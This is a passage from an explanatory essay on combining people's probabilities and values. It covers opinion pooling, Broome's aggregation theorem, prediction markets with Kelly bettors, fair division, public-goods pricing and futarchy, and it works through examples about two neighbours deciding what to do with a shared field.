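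Worse, the group's choice depends on how the outcomes are listed. If somebody merges the orchard and the pond into a single outcome called "dig", Ann and Ben both give it a utility of 5, and the group chooses to dig.

Ngo, who wrote the coalitional sketch, also co-wrote a paper with a more favourable result for geometric pooling, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025). The paper represents each agent by one probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. It proves that combining several agents can make every one of them strictly better off under geometric pooling with three or more outcomes, but not under linear pooling or with only two outcomes. Because each agent's distribution serves as both belief and value, the result doesn't cover people like Ann and Ben, whose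 two measures can vary separately.

### When forecasts differ

People often don't start from a common forecast. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that one-off events, such as a hypothetical war in 2060, may have no objective probabilities for people to agree on.

Let $U_i(A) = Q_i(A)/P_i(A)$ be the value that person $i$ gives to an event $A$. If we pool both measures linearly with the same weights, the group's value is

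$$\frac{Q(A)}{P(A)} = \frac{\sum_i w_i P_i(A)\,U_i(A)}{\sum_i w_i P_i(A)}.$$

This is an average of the members' values, but each member's weight is multiplied by the probability they give to $A$, so the weights change from one event to the next. Ann gives digging a probability of 0.8 and her neighbor Dora gives it 0.2, so Ann's opinion of digging counts four times as much as Dora's. Dora's opinion of the meadow counts four times as much as Ann's. When the group compares the two, it mostly compares Ann's opinion of digging with Dora's opinion of the meadow.

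This can override a preference that everyone shares. Give Ann and Ben these measures, with equal weights:

| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ann's shouldness | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Ann's value | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Ben's probability | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Ben's shouldness | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Ben's value | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.76 |
| Pooled probability | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.275 |
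| Pooled shouldness | 0.16 | 0.445 | 0.395 |
| Group's value | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.44 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the orchard to the pond, but the group values the pond almost twice as highly as the orchard. Because Ben thinks the orchard is likely, his low valuation of it counts for five-sixths of the group's. Ann is nearly sure of a pond, so her fairly high valuation of it counts for almost all of the group's.

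Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are merged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of cases that ended in death was higher in China than in Italy within every age group, but higher in Italy overall because its patients were older. In the table, Ann and Ben correspond to the age groups, and the orchard and the pond correspond to the countries. The reversal can't happen if the members agree on how much more likely one event is than the other, because each member then has the same share of the weight on both events.

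If the orchard and the pond are final outcomes, Ann and Ben simply like orchards better than ponds, and their preference doesn't depend on their forecasts. That makes the usual justification for overriding unanimity, that the members agree only because their forecasts differ, a poor reason to override theirs. Mongin defends a position of this kind for uncertain prospects.

Broome would question whether an orchard is ever a final outcome, since a more detailed description turns it into an uncertain prospect. He allows that possible worlds, with every detail filled in, might qualify as final outcomes. The table still works if its three columns are possible worlds, so his objection doesn't save the pooling rule.

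This goes wrong because Ann's forecast counts twice, once in the probability pool and again in her shouldness. We can remove the double counting by having the members pool their probabilities first and then recalculate their shouldness from the group's forecast. The orchard then scores 1.02 and the pond 0.81, so the orchard ranks higher, as both members would want. But this method again amounts to taking a weighted sum of utilities. In a market, the shouldness traders would also have to wait for the probability prices and use them even when they were sure the prices were wrong.

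A person could also have different weights in the two markets. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of an orchard and a 20% chance of a pond, Ben thinks the reverse, and neither cares which they get. Each person's shouldness then equals their probability. If they have equal weight in the probability pool but Ann has 90% of the weight in the shouldness pool, the pooled probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the pooled shouldness is 0.74 and 0.26. The group values the orchard at 1.48 and the pond at 0.52, so it strongly prefers the orchard even though both members are indifferent. Traders win and lose money at different rates in different markets, so even if a person starts with the same weight in both, the two weights are unlikely to stay equal.

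### The same preferences in different measures

Bolker's uniqueness theorem creates a further problem, since many pairs of measures fit the same person's preferences over events. In the earlier example with three equally likely outcomes, where the group preferred the orchard to the pond by 1.25 to 1, Ann's shouldness was 2/3 for the orchard and 1/6 for each of the others. We can keep her shouldness and replace her probability for each outcome with the average of its probability and its shouldness, which gives the orchard 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, without changing any of her preferences.

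The pooled probabilities are now 5/12, 7/24 and 7/24, and the pooled shouldness is unchanged. The orchard's value falls to 1 and the pond's rises to 1.14. The same preferences for Ann and Ben can therefore give either answer, depending on how we write Ann's down.

A supporter of the two markets can reply that Ann's dollar bets would show that she thinks the three outcomes are equally likely. If a dollar is worth about the same to her in each outcome, those bets determine which pair to use, except for the zero point of her utility. Her bets on the field give no information about where that zero should be, and moving it was enough to reverse the group's ranking.

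### What Broome proved

Broome's 1990 paper looks at the problem from the other end. It assumes that the group's preferences satisfy both Bolker's axioms and the unanimity condition, and asks what the measures must then look like. For each person he uses the measure $\nu_i$ whose total is zero, which is shouldness minus probability, up to a choice of unit. He also assumes that for every person there is some event that matters to them and is neutral to everyone else, meaning that the others would be neither pleased nor sorry to learn of it. It follows that

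$$\nu_{\text{group}} = e_1\nu_1 + \dots + e_n\nu_n,$$

with positive weights $e_i$.

This supports half of the proposal, because the unanimity condition forces the group to combine this measure by adding. Setting the total to zero also removes the zero-point problem, since adding 10 to Ann's utilities leaves $\nu$ unchanged. But the condition doesn't fix the weights, so somebody must still choose the exchange rate between Ann's utilities and Ben's.

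Pooling $P$ and $Q$ linearly with common weights satisfies the equation, but it produced the table in which the group overrode Ann and Ben, so the fault must lie in the other measure. Broome shows that the group's utility is a sum of the members' utilities if we can rewrite the members' and the group's preferences so that they all use the same probabilities. He also says, without proving it, that the group's utility is such a sum only if we can do this. But his assumptions so far guarantee agreement only about events that everyone finds neutral.

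One of his counterexamples shows what can happen in other cases. In terms of the field, a wood becomes a fourth possible outcome. Ann and Ben both think the four outcomes are equally likely.

| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Group's utility | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group's probability | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

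The group has probabilities that neither member holds, but it meets the unanimity condition for every event. "Meadow or wood" is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and "meadow or pond" is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben. A group that averaged their utilities would be indifferent between the two. This group values them at 0.4 and 0.67, so it prefers "meadow or pond", as Ben does. It considers the wood more likely than the pond, so including the wood lowers the value of the pair more.

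Broome's group is an example of the two-measure proposal. We get it by representing Ann's preferences with extra probability on what she likes and Ben's with extra probability on what he dislikes, then pooling the results with equal weights. Broome notes that resetting the group's probabilities to those Ann and Ben share produces a different group, which does add up utilities. Both groups respect every unanimous preference, so we can't use unanimity to choose between them.

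Broome needs much stronger assumptions to show that everyone's probabilities must agree. One is that for any level of good or bad a person can experience, there is an event that is exactly that good or bad for them and neutral for everyone else. He thinks this is implausible, because most people put something like a nuclear war near the bottom of their scale, and few things are that bad for one person but neutral for everyone else. The other assumption is that everyone's utility is unbounded above and below.

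That assumption rules out shouldness, which can't be constructed for anyone whose utility is unbounded in both directions. Broome's full theorem therefore never applies to a group whose members' values can all be written as shouldness, and only the weaker results are available for such a group.

Broome had expected the extra freedom in Jeffrey's theory to make it easier to find a group utility that is a sum, but he found that it made this harder. He came to suspect that other versions of Harsanyi's theorem succeed partly because they demand preferences over gambles that could never exist. He has more faith in a version about what is good for people rather than what they prefer, since he argues that betterness under uncertainty presupposes one set of probabilities for everyone. That version needs only the mild assumption about neutral events, but it doesn't help a group whose forecasts differ.

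### Choosing a plan in advance

The researcher Abram Demski has suggested that a coalition could average the arrows its members draw for each event, with probability as the horizontal coordinate. He believed that this "works fine" but said he hadn't worked it out in detail. Averaging arrows is linear pooling of both measures, and Demski is right that it works for the purpose he had in mind, where members merge their preferences to choose an efficient joint policy, a complete plan for what to do in every situation. The unanimity counterexample therefore doesn't refute him, though it seems to.

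Suppose Ann and Ben fix their utility scales in advance and draw one arrow for each policy, covering everything that might happen under it. Both are certain that something will happen, so every arrow has a horizontal coordinate of 1. The averaged vertical coordinate is

$$w_A\,E_A[u_A] + w_B\,E_B[u_B],$$

where each person calculates expected utility from their own forecast. If both prefer one policy to another, it gets the higher score. Suppose they could simply choose to have an orchard or a pond. With the measures that gave the perverse result, the orchard would score 0.8 and the pond 0.65.

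Every efficient policy maximises such a sum for some choice of weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes the sum as the expected utility of an imaginary agent who believes that the toss of a weighted coin has determined whose outlook is correct. If the coin came up for Ann, the world works as she thinks and her utilities are the ones to satisfy, and likewise for Ben.

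In the earlier choice, adding Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, each based on their own forecast, gives 9.75 for working with the ground and 5.45 for working against it. The group therefore works with the ground, as both of them want. Under the rule that averaged their forecasts first, it would have worked against the ground.

The drawback, as with any group utility that depends on the state of the world, is that the group no longer has definite beliefs of its own. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considers an insurer who must combine several experts' preferences into a single ranking, and writes that with such utilities "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." He tries to recover the probabilities by also considering what people would prefer if they held a given set of forecasts. But the impossibility then returns wherever the experts' utilities are varied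 enough, and the insurer has to copy one expert's relative probabilities there. This drawback might matter a good deal to an insurer, but not to two people who only need a plan for their field.

Demski's averaging stops working when the group compares events instead of policies, and digging is an event in the original drawing. Dora's arrow for digging is short because she doubts it will happen. If the group uses the averaged arrow to decide, Ann has more say than Dora about digging only because she expected the group to dig. Members could gain influence over an option by predicting that the group would choose it. Critch's formulas leave out the probabilities of the group's own actions, so members' weights depend only on how well they predict what the group later observes.

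The two proposed markets compare events, with shares in the orchard, the pond and the meadow, and the shouldness prices must add up to a dollar. Opening a separate pair of markets for each policy wouldn't help, because the prices in each market would also add up to a dollar, giving every policy a value of exactly 1. To choose between policies, the group needs the total shouldness of each, measured on scales fixed beforehand, and rescaling the prices to add up to a dollar removes that total.

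## How does a market combine beliefs, and when does it also combine preferences?

A market combines beliefs using a formula and weights that depend on how much money the traders have and how they feel about risk, whereas a group using an opinion pool chooses both in advance. The market's weights also change whenever a bet pays out. Markets combine beliefs well this way. They can also combine preferences when people are dividing goods that each person can keep, but the same methods have problems when everyone must share one outcome.

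### Wealth as weight

Suppose Ann and Ben bet every Friday on whether it will rain on Saturday. Ann always gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Ben always gives it 0.4. Each starts with $30 and tries to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Gamblers call this Kelly betting. Over an endless series of bets, a person who bets this way will, with probability 1, become richer than an otherwise identical person who bets differently.

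If a share in rain costs $c$, a Kelly bettor whose probability $p$ is above $c$ stakes a fraction $(p-c)/(1-c)$ of their wealth on rain. One whose probability is below $c$ stakes $(c-p)/c$ against it. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that the two sides balance when

$$c = \sum_i w_i p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s share of all the money. The price is therefore a linear pool with wealth as the weights, which here gives 60 cents. At that price Ann stakes half her money, $15, on 25 shares in rain. Ben stakes a third of his, $10, on 25 shares in a dry day at 40 cents each.

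| | Before the bet | After rain | After a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's money | $30 | $40 | $15 |
| Ben's money | $30 | $20 | $45 |
| Ann's share of the money | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Price of rain at the next bet | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If it rains, each person's share of the money changes by a factor of $p_i/c$. Bayes' rule changes the probability that each person is the right forecaster by the same factor, so an observer who began by giving Ann and Ben equal chances would now give Ann 2/3. Raiffa's theorem requires this same shift in weights when a linear pool is updated on new information, and the traders produce it just by settling their bets.

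This limits how badly the price can do. Beygelzimer and colleagues charge each forecast a penalty of $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the prices have a total penalty of $L$ and person $i$'s forecasts have a total of $L_i$, that person ends up with a share $w_i e^{L-L_i}$ of the money. Nobody can own more than all of it, so

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

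If two people start with equal money, the prices can fall at most 0.69 behind the better forecaster, regardless of the number of Saturdays or the weather. In a simulation with 100 bettors and an event that happened half the time, the price closely followed the observed frequency over 150 rounds, although no bettor changed their beliefs.

Cautious gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving one's belief part of the way towards the price and then placing a full Kelly bet. A person's weight in the price is their wealth times that fraction, so people who trust their own judgement less have less influence on it. In a simulation where everybody staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price became more volatile, as if it gave recent rounds extra weight.

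In a shouldness market, money would drift in the same way towards whoever best predicted how the shares paid out.

### How attitudes to risk choose the pool

Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief Through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, proposed treating the prices at which traders stop trading as the group's belief. They argued that this could justify the expert weights that statisticians otherwise have to pick themselves. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, worked out which pooling rule results from each of several attitudes to risk.

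Suppose a trader's utility for wealth $x$ is $-e^{-x}$. This person makes the same bets whether rich or poor, and if outcome $k$ costs $c_k$, they hold

$$\ln p_k - \ln c_k + \text{constant}$$

shares in it. Every share that one trader buys, another must sell, so the holdings sum to zero. The logarithm of each price is then the average of the traders' log probabilities, up to a constant, which makes the prices a geometric pool. Ann and Ben would trade at 62 cents. They would still trade at 62 cents the next week, because their wealth doesn't affect their bets. These traders never shift weight towards the better forecaster.

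A trader who is indifferent to risk but can't go into debt stakes everything on whichever side looks better. It isn't quite right that the resulting price for a yes-or-no question is the median belief weighted by wealth, as Storkey has it. Suppose ten people have a dollar each, and six give an event a probability of 0.9 while four give it 0.1. The median is 0.9, but at 90 cents the four doubters would buy 40 shares against the event and the six believers could afford fewer than seven for it. The bets balance at 60 cents, where each side buys ten shares.

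Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) give the exact formula for equal budgets in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*. With $n$ traders, the price is the median of their beliefs and $n-1$ imaginary beliefs at $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. For Ann and Ben, this is the median of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Traders' attitude to risk | Resulting pool | Ann and Ben's price |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | Linear, weighted by wealth | 0.60 |
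| Exponential utility | Geometric | 0.62 |
| Indifferent to risk | Median with imaginary beliefs | 0.50 |

In a market with many risk-neutral traders, a price of 60 cents means that people who think the event is at least 60% likely hold 60% of the money. The traders' average belief, weighted by wealth, could be anything from 36% to 84%, which is why Manski objected to treating such prices as average beliefs.

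In small markets there may be nobody to trade with, so many use a market scoring rule, an automated market maker introduced by the economist Robin Hanson. It quotes a price, accepts any trade and adjusts the price after each one. A trader who is indifferent to risk and thinks only about the current trade moves the price all the way to their own belief, so it no longer reflects the beliefs of earlier traders. Chakraborty and Das (2015), in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, prove that a risk-averse trader moves the price only part of the way, so each new price pools the old price with the latest trader's belief. With the most common scoring rule and exponential utility, this is a geometric pool.

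The order of trading then matters. Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and each trader's caution leads them to give equal weight to the old price and their own belief. If Ann trades first, she moves the price to 0.67 and Ben brings it down to 0.54. If Ben trades first, he moves it to 0.45 and Ann raises it to 0.64.

### The betting pool at the racetrack

In pari-mutuel betting, which racetracks use, all the stakes go into one pot, and the people who backed the winner divide it in proportion to what they staked. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale used this system to define a consensus of several people's probabilities. Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, restate Eisenberg and Gale's conditions. Everyone bets their whole budget. The price $\pi_j$ of horse $j$ is the fraction of all the money bet on it. Person $i$, who believes horse $j$ will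 win with probability $p_{ij}$, bets only on horses with the highest ratio $p_{ij}/\pi_j$, since $i$ expects the best return from those. Eisenberg and Gale proved that exactly one set of prices meets these conditions.

Brown and Lin describe how bettors could reach those prices. If bettors are drawn one at a time at random from a large population, and each puts a dollar on the horse that looks best at the current odds, the odds converge to the equilibrium with probability 1. In a two-horse race, under a standard model of how opinions vary, the favourite's equilibrium price is below the bettors' average belief that it will win. In one example, the average belief is 0.667 and the price is 0.618. This may partly explain why favourites at many racetracks are better bets than longshots.

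If Ann and Ben bet on the weather this way with equal budgets, both prices are 0.5. Ann bets everything on rain because her ratio is 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day. Ben bets everything on a dry day because his ratio is 1.2 for a dry day and 0.8 for rain.

### The same numbers as a division of goods

Ann and Ben also need to divide a crate of plums and a crate of walnuts they picked. For Ann, the plums make up 80% of the harvest's value and the walnuts 20%, while for Ben the plums make up 40% and the walnuts 60%. Half a crate is worth half as much to them as a whole one. They each take the same number of tokens and look for prices at which everything sells.

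| | As a bet | As a division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Ann's probabilities of rain and a dry day | The shares of plums and walnuts in Ann's total value |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | Ben's probabilities of rain and a dry day | The shares of plums and walnuts in Ben's total value |
| Equal budgets | Equal stakes | Equal claims on the harvest |
| Prices of 0.5 | Half the money is on rain | Each crate costs half the tokens |
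| Result | Ann wins the pot if it rains, Ben if it stays dry | Ann gets the plums, Ben the walnuts |
| Value to Ann | She expects 80% of the pot | She gets 80% of the value |
| Value to Ben | He expects 60% of the pot | He gets 60% of the value |

Economists call this way of dividing goods market equilibrium from equal budgets. It combines preferences in the sense that it maximises the product of Ann's and Ben's values. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and moving any plums to Ben or any walnuts to Ann lowers it. With unequal budgets, each person's value is raised to the power of their budget share before multiplying. When the group multiplied utilities to choose a future for the field, its ranking depended on where each person put their zero, but a harvest has a natural zero, which is getting none of it.

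Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2019) prove in *An Equivalence between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms* that the correspondence extends well beyond this one method. Suppose bettors stake $W$ dollars in total. For each outcome, the organiser needs a rule for dividing at most $W$ dollars among them if that outcome occurs. This is the same problem as dividing goods, with the dollars paid out if it rains in place of the plums and the dollars paid out if it stays dry in place of the walnuts. Any betting scheme in which the organiser can't lose money is therefore also a scheme for dividing goods, and vice versa.

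The desirable properties of betting schemes and methods of dividing goods also correspond. A betting scheme rewards honest forecasts exactly when the matching division method rewards honest reports of value. If a scheme rewards honesty, bettors expect at least to break even exactly when the matching method gives everyone a fair share of the goods by their own valuation. Efficiency also carries over, as long as the organiser keeps nothing.

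Market equilibrium is efficient, but people can gain by misreporting their values. Suppose Ann claims that plums make up only 45% of the harvest's value to her. The price of plums falls to 0.45, so her tokens buy the whole crate and 9% of the walnuts. By her real values, she gets 0.82 instead of 0.80. She gains because pretending to be more like Ben makes the plums cheaper.

The literature on betting offers a remedy in proper scoring rules, which pay forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by stating their real probabilities. If we treated each person's score for a crate as the portion of it they receive, honesty would also be their best strategy here. But as *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) points out, the portions might not add up to one crate. A weighted score wagering mechanism avoids this by paying each person according to how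 far their score is above or below the average.

Suppose the score is 1 minus the squared error. Ann then scores 0.96 for plums and 0.36 for walnuts, and Ben scores 0.64 and 0.84. Ann receives 58% of the plums and 38% of the walnuts, and Ben gets the rest. Each values their portion at 0.54, slightly more than half the harvest, and either would have done worse by lying. Freeman and colleagues believe these were the first division methods under which every lie makes the liar worse off.

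Ensuring honesty leaves Ann and Ben with less than market equilibrium, which would have given Ann 0.80 and Ben 0.60. Freeman and colleagues found a similar loss when they simulated bets using real forecasts of 1,643 American football games. Under the scoring method, bettors expected by their own forecasts to get back 9% more than they had staked. Under a method designed for dividing scarce goods, which rewards honesty less strictly, they expected 33% more, although about 4% of them expected to lose a tiny amount. James Schummer proved that the only division rules that are both efficient and proof against lying are dictatorial. By the equivalence, this also holds for betting, so any non-dictatorial method that is proof against lying must lose some efficiency.

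### When everyone gets the same outcome

Buyers in an ordinary market all face the same prices and take home different amounts. But Ann and Ben share their field, so if it becomes an orchard, it becomes an orchard for both of them. For shared goods like this, the economist Erik Lindahl proposed giving each person their own prices, set so that everyone wants the same amounts and the payments cover the cost.

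Suppose Ann and Ben decide to plant the field with a mixture of plum and walnut trees that both will enjoy, and each pays half the total cost. If $x$ is the fraction given to plums, each has a utility of

$$a\ln x + (1-a)\ln(1-x),$$

where $a$ is 0.8 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. A person with this utility spends a fraction $a$ of their budget on plums, whatever the prices. Plums therefore receive 60% of the money and 60% of the field, the same number as in the Kelly market. Ann's personal prices are two-thirds of the cost of the plum trees and a quarter of the cost of the walnut trees, and Ben's cover the rest. These fractions are also the shares of the money that Ann held after a wet Saturday and after a dry one, because the formulas are identical.

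To set these prices, however, somebody has to know Ann's and Ben's real values. Chambers and colleagues study a group that has to ask its members what they believe. The members have the same tastes but different beliefs, and the group averages their reported beliefs to decide how to invest its money. With logarithmic utility, each member's payoff has the same form as the payoff for the trees, so we can read the results as being about tastes. In that reading, Ann claims to care only about plums, Ben claims to care only about walnuts, and half the field goes to each.

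The paper proves more generally that when every member's report is the best reply to the others', the reports match the bets that risk-indifferent people with equal budgets would make in a pari-mutuel pool. The group's average then equals the pool's prices, which are 0.5 and 0.5 for Ann and Ben.

With more than two outcomes, exaggeration can hurt everyone. Suppose Ann wants half the field for an orchard and half for a pond, and Ben wants half for a pond and half for a meadow. If both report honestly, their reports average to a quarter orchard, half pond and a quarter meadow. But each can rely on the other to ask for some pond, so Ann asks for only a third pond and two-thirds orchard, and Ben for only a third pond and two-thirds meadow. The field ends up a third each of orchard, pond and meadow, which both like less than the honest result. The same reports and prices would have divided the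 winnings efficiently in a betting pool, but Chambers and colleagues point out that this efficiency doesn't carry over to public goods.

Ann also has an incentive to understate her taste for plums when she is buying them for herself, but to overstate it when she is asking for a shared field of plum trees. Betting on the field doesn't remove her incentive to overstate. Ann and Ben can trade orchard and pond shares to divide their dollars efficiently in each possible future, but this doesn't determine which future they should choose.

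### What a price mixes together

Even the price of an ordinary share reflects more than belief. The most Ann will pay for a share that pays a dollar only if it rains depends on how likely she thinks rain is and how much she would value an extra dollar if it rained. Robert Nau describes risk-neutral probabilities as products of probabilities and relative marginal utilities for money, where marginal utility is the value of one more dollar.

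After the first Friday's trading, Ann will have $40 if it rains and $15 if it doesn't. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1 divided by her wealth. Multiplying that by her probability for each outcome gives 0.8/40 and 0.2/15, which rescale to risk-neutral probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Ben will have $20 if it rains and $45 if it doesn't, so his products are 0.4/20 and 0.6/45, which also rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. They stop trading because their risk-neutral probabilities agree, although Ann still believes the chance of rain is 0.8 and Ben still believes it is 0.4. Chakraborty and Das prove that a market scoring rule also elicits a risk-averse trader's risk-neutral probability rather than their actual belief.

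Risk-neutral probabilities resemble shouldness, which is also a probability multiplied by a kind of utility and rescaled. But they use the value of an extra dollar in an outcome, while shouldness uses the value of the outcome itself, and the two values often move in opposite directions. Suppose Ann gives a drought a probability of 0.5, and she will have $50 if it comes and $100 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in a drought, so her risk-neutral probability of a drought is 2/3. If money is all she cares about, her shouldness for a drought is below 0.5, because a drought would leave her poorer. Someone who read her risk-neutral probability as shouldness would wrongly conclude that she wants a drought, when she only wants insurance against one.

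An observer can't tell from the price how much of it comes from belief, either. Ann would also pay 67 cents if she gave a drought a probability of 2/3 and valued a dollar equally with or without one. To separate the two explanations, the observer needs to know something about her wealth and attitude to risk.

### Whether a market has preferences of its own

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a market can't in general be described as a single person with a utility function, even if it combines its traders' preferences. A market can lack a utility function even when no series of trades could drain its resources for nothing. The trades it will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which prices don't show and earlier trades have changed.

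Suppose Ann and Ben trade peppers and mushrooms, an example adapted from one that Wentworth discussed with the AI researcher Nate Soares. Ann's utility is $2\ln(\text{peppers}) + \ln(\text{mushrooms})$, and Ben's is $\ln(\text{peppers}) + 2\ln(\text{mushrooms})$. An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

| | Ann owns nearly everything | Ben owns nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Peppers | 120,000 | 30,000 |
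| Mushrooms | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Price of a mushroom | 3 peppers | 3 peppers |
| Response to the offer | Ann accepts | Ben refuses |

An outsider who saw only the price couldn't tell which response to expect.

Soares replied that a group can have preferences over who gets what, rather than over total quantities of peppers and mushrooms. It is then reasonable to treat a gain for Ann differently from the same gain for Ben.

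Wentworth answered that a market would still miss sure gains. Suppose one offer takes a pepper from Ann and gives Ben two mushrooms, and another gives Ann three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Ben. Each blocks the offer that takes something from them, although accepting both would leave Ann two peppers better off and Ben no worse off. Soares replied that sensible people would accept both offers, and Ann would then give Ben a pepper. If the rules forbade such transfers, they could still agree in advance to accept offers that favour only one of them, as long as both expected to gain overall.

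This persuaded Wentworth, who wrote in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the earlier argument had considered only direct trades and overlooked contracts. The post imagines two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. One prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. The other prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The first person vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore miss a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

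Under the contract, each person gives up their veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, and the only overall change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The post argues that people have a reason to keep signing such contracts until a single utility function describes the group's choices.

The argument is informal, and there are reasons to doubt it. People who disagree about which offers are coming may not find probabilities they both accept, though the post suggests they could then bet on the disagreement. Contracts also cost something to write, and people who hide information from each other can miss deals that would benefit them all.

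Soares also accepted that the members' utility functions don't determine which contract they will sign. Many contracts would make both people better off, and to choose one they need something more, such as a shared idea of what is fair. In the Kelly market, starting wealth plays this role. The $40 and $15 that Ann holds for a wet and a dry Saturday, with the rest going to Ben, are the amounts that maximise

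$$\tfrac12 E_{\text{Ann}}[\ln(\text{Ann's money})] + \tfrac12 E_{\text{Ben}}[\ln(\text{Ben's money})],$$

where each expectation uses that person's own forecast and the weights are their shares of the money at the start. After a wet Saturday, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, as they would under Critch's agreement. If Ann and Ben then use their money to buy things they both have to live with, Ann's tastes will count for twice as much as Ben's, because she was better at predicting rain.

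## What could settle a bet about value?

Ann and Ben can bet on rain because by the end of Saturday they will know whether it rained and who owes whom. No comparable event settles a shouldness share. The reply to Ngo proposed settling these shares by whatever the coalition eventually decides on, which can be made precise in several ways. Each gives traders something definite to forecast, but the price then combines their beliefs about it, which may have little to do with what they value.

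### What a shouldness share would have to pay

The price of a share that pays one dollar if its outcome occurs tracks $P$. For the price to track $Q$, a share in outcome $x$ should pay $u(x)/m$ dollars if $x$ occurs, where $m$ is the average utility, and nothing otherwise. Cara's shares would pay 83 cents for an orchard, $1.67 for a pond and 42 cents for a meadow. Multiplying each payment by her probability for that outcome gives her shouldness.

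Anyone can look over the hedge and see which of Cara's shares should pay, but not how much. Cara can write the amounts into the contract herself, once she has picked a zero for her utilities. Ann and Ben would have to agree on one list of amounts, which is the task they wanted the market to do for them.

### A welfare index chosen by vote

In *Futarchy*, Hanson leaves the amounts to ordinary politics, under the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and calculate it after the fact, while speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly implied that it would raise expected welfare.

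In an essay for the Cato Institute, Hanson suggests that legislatures could first define welfare as a discounted sum of future GDP and refine the definition later, perhaps to include leisure, health, happiness, inequality and the environment. Legislators would also have to decide whose welfare counts and how much, so statute would settle the interpersonal comparison that Harsanyi's theorem left open. Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, mentions giving a relative weight of 10% to any person anywhere and 50% to allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants.

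Ann and Ben could do the same on a small scale. Suppose they agree on an index of 0.9 for an orchard, 0.6 for a pond and 1.1 for a meadow, proportional to the sums of their original utilities. They trade two kinds of share. If the outcome occurs, one pays a dollar and the other pays the index in dollars.

| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed index | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Price of a share that pays $1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
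| Price of a share that pays the index | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Dividing the second price by the first gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, for digging and 1.1 for the meadow, so the group leaves the field alone. This is the two-market proposal of 2025, with the utilities supplied from outside. Dividing each price in the bottom row by the row's total, 0.82, would turn the prices into shouldness, but the group would lose the total it needs to compare whole policies.

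The market combines only the traders' beliefs about what will happen and how the index will measure it. People decided beforehand, by vote or negotiation, how the index would weigh their values. If Ann exaggerated her love of orchards at that stage, no trader can profit by correcting her.

The line between the two stages can also be drawn in the wrong place, because people often want something for what they believe it leads to. Suppose Ann and Ben write "number of fruit trees" into their index because they think fruit trees attract songbirds. If they are wrong, traders who know better can't express this through the price, because they earn money only by forecasting the number of trees. An index of songbirds would have let traders correct the mistake.

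Even with a perfect index, conditional bets have a separate problem. To compare digging with not digging, traders can bet on the index under each choice, and the bets on the choice the group doesn't make are called off. The resulting prices reflect what tends to accompany digging, which may differ from what digging causes. Suppose half of all springs are dry, and the index is 1 after a dry spring and 0.6 after a wet one, whether or not Ann and Ben dig. If traders expect them to dig after three-quarters of dry springs and a quarter of wet ones, the price of the index is 0.9 given digging and 0.7 given not digging. A group that followed these prices would dig, although digging achieves nothing. Critics found the same confusion of evidence with cause in Jeffrey's theory. One remedy is to make some of the decisions at random and settle only the bets on those, but few groups would want to choose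 their policies that way.

In BBC Focus (2009), Hanson recommended speculative markets as a way to collect information "at least when we eventually learn the outcome". He doesn't suggest that markets could supply the values too.

### A later vote or panel

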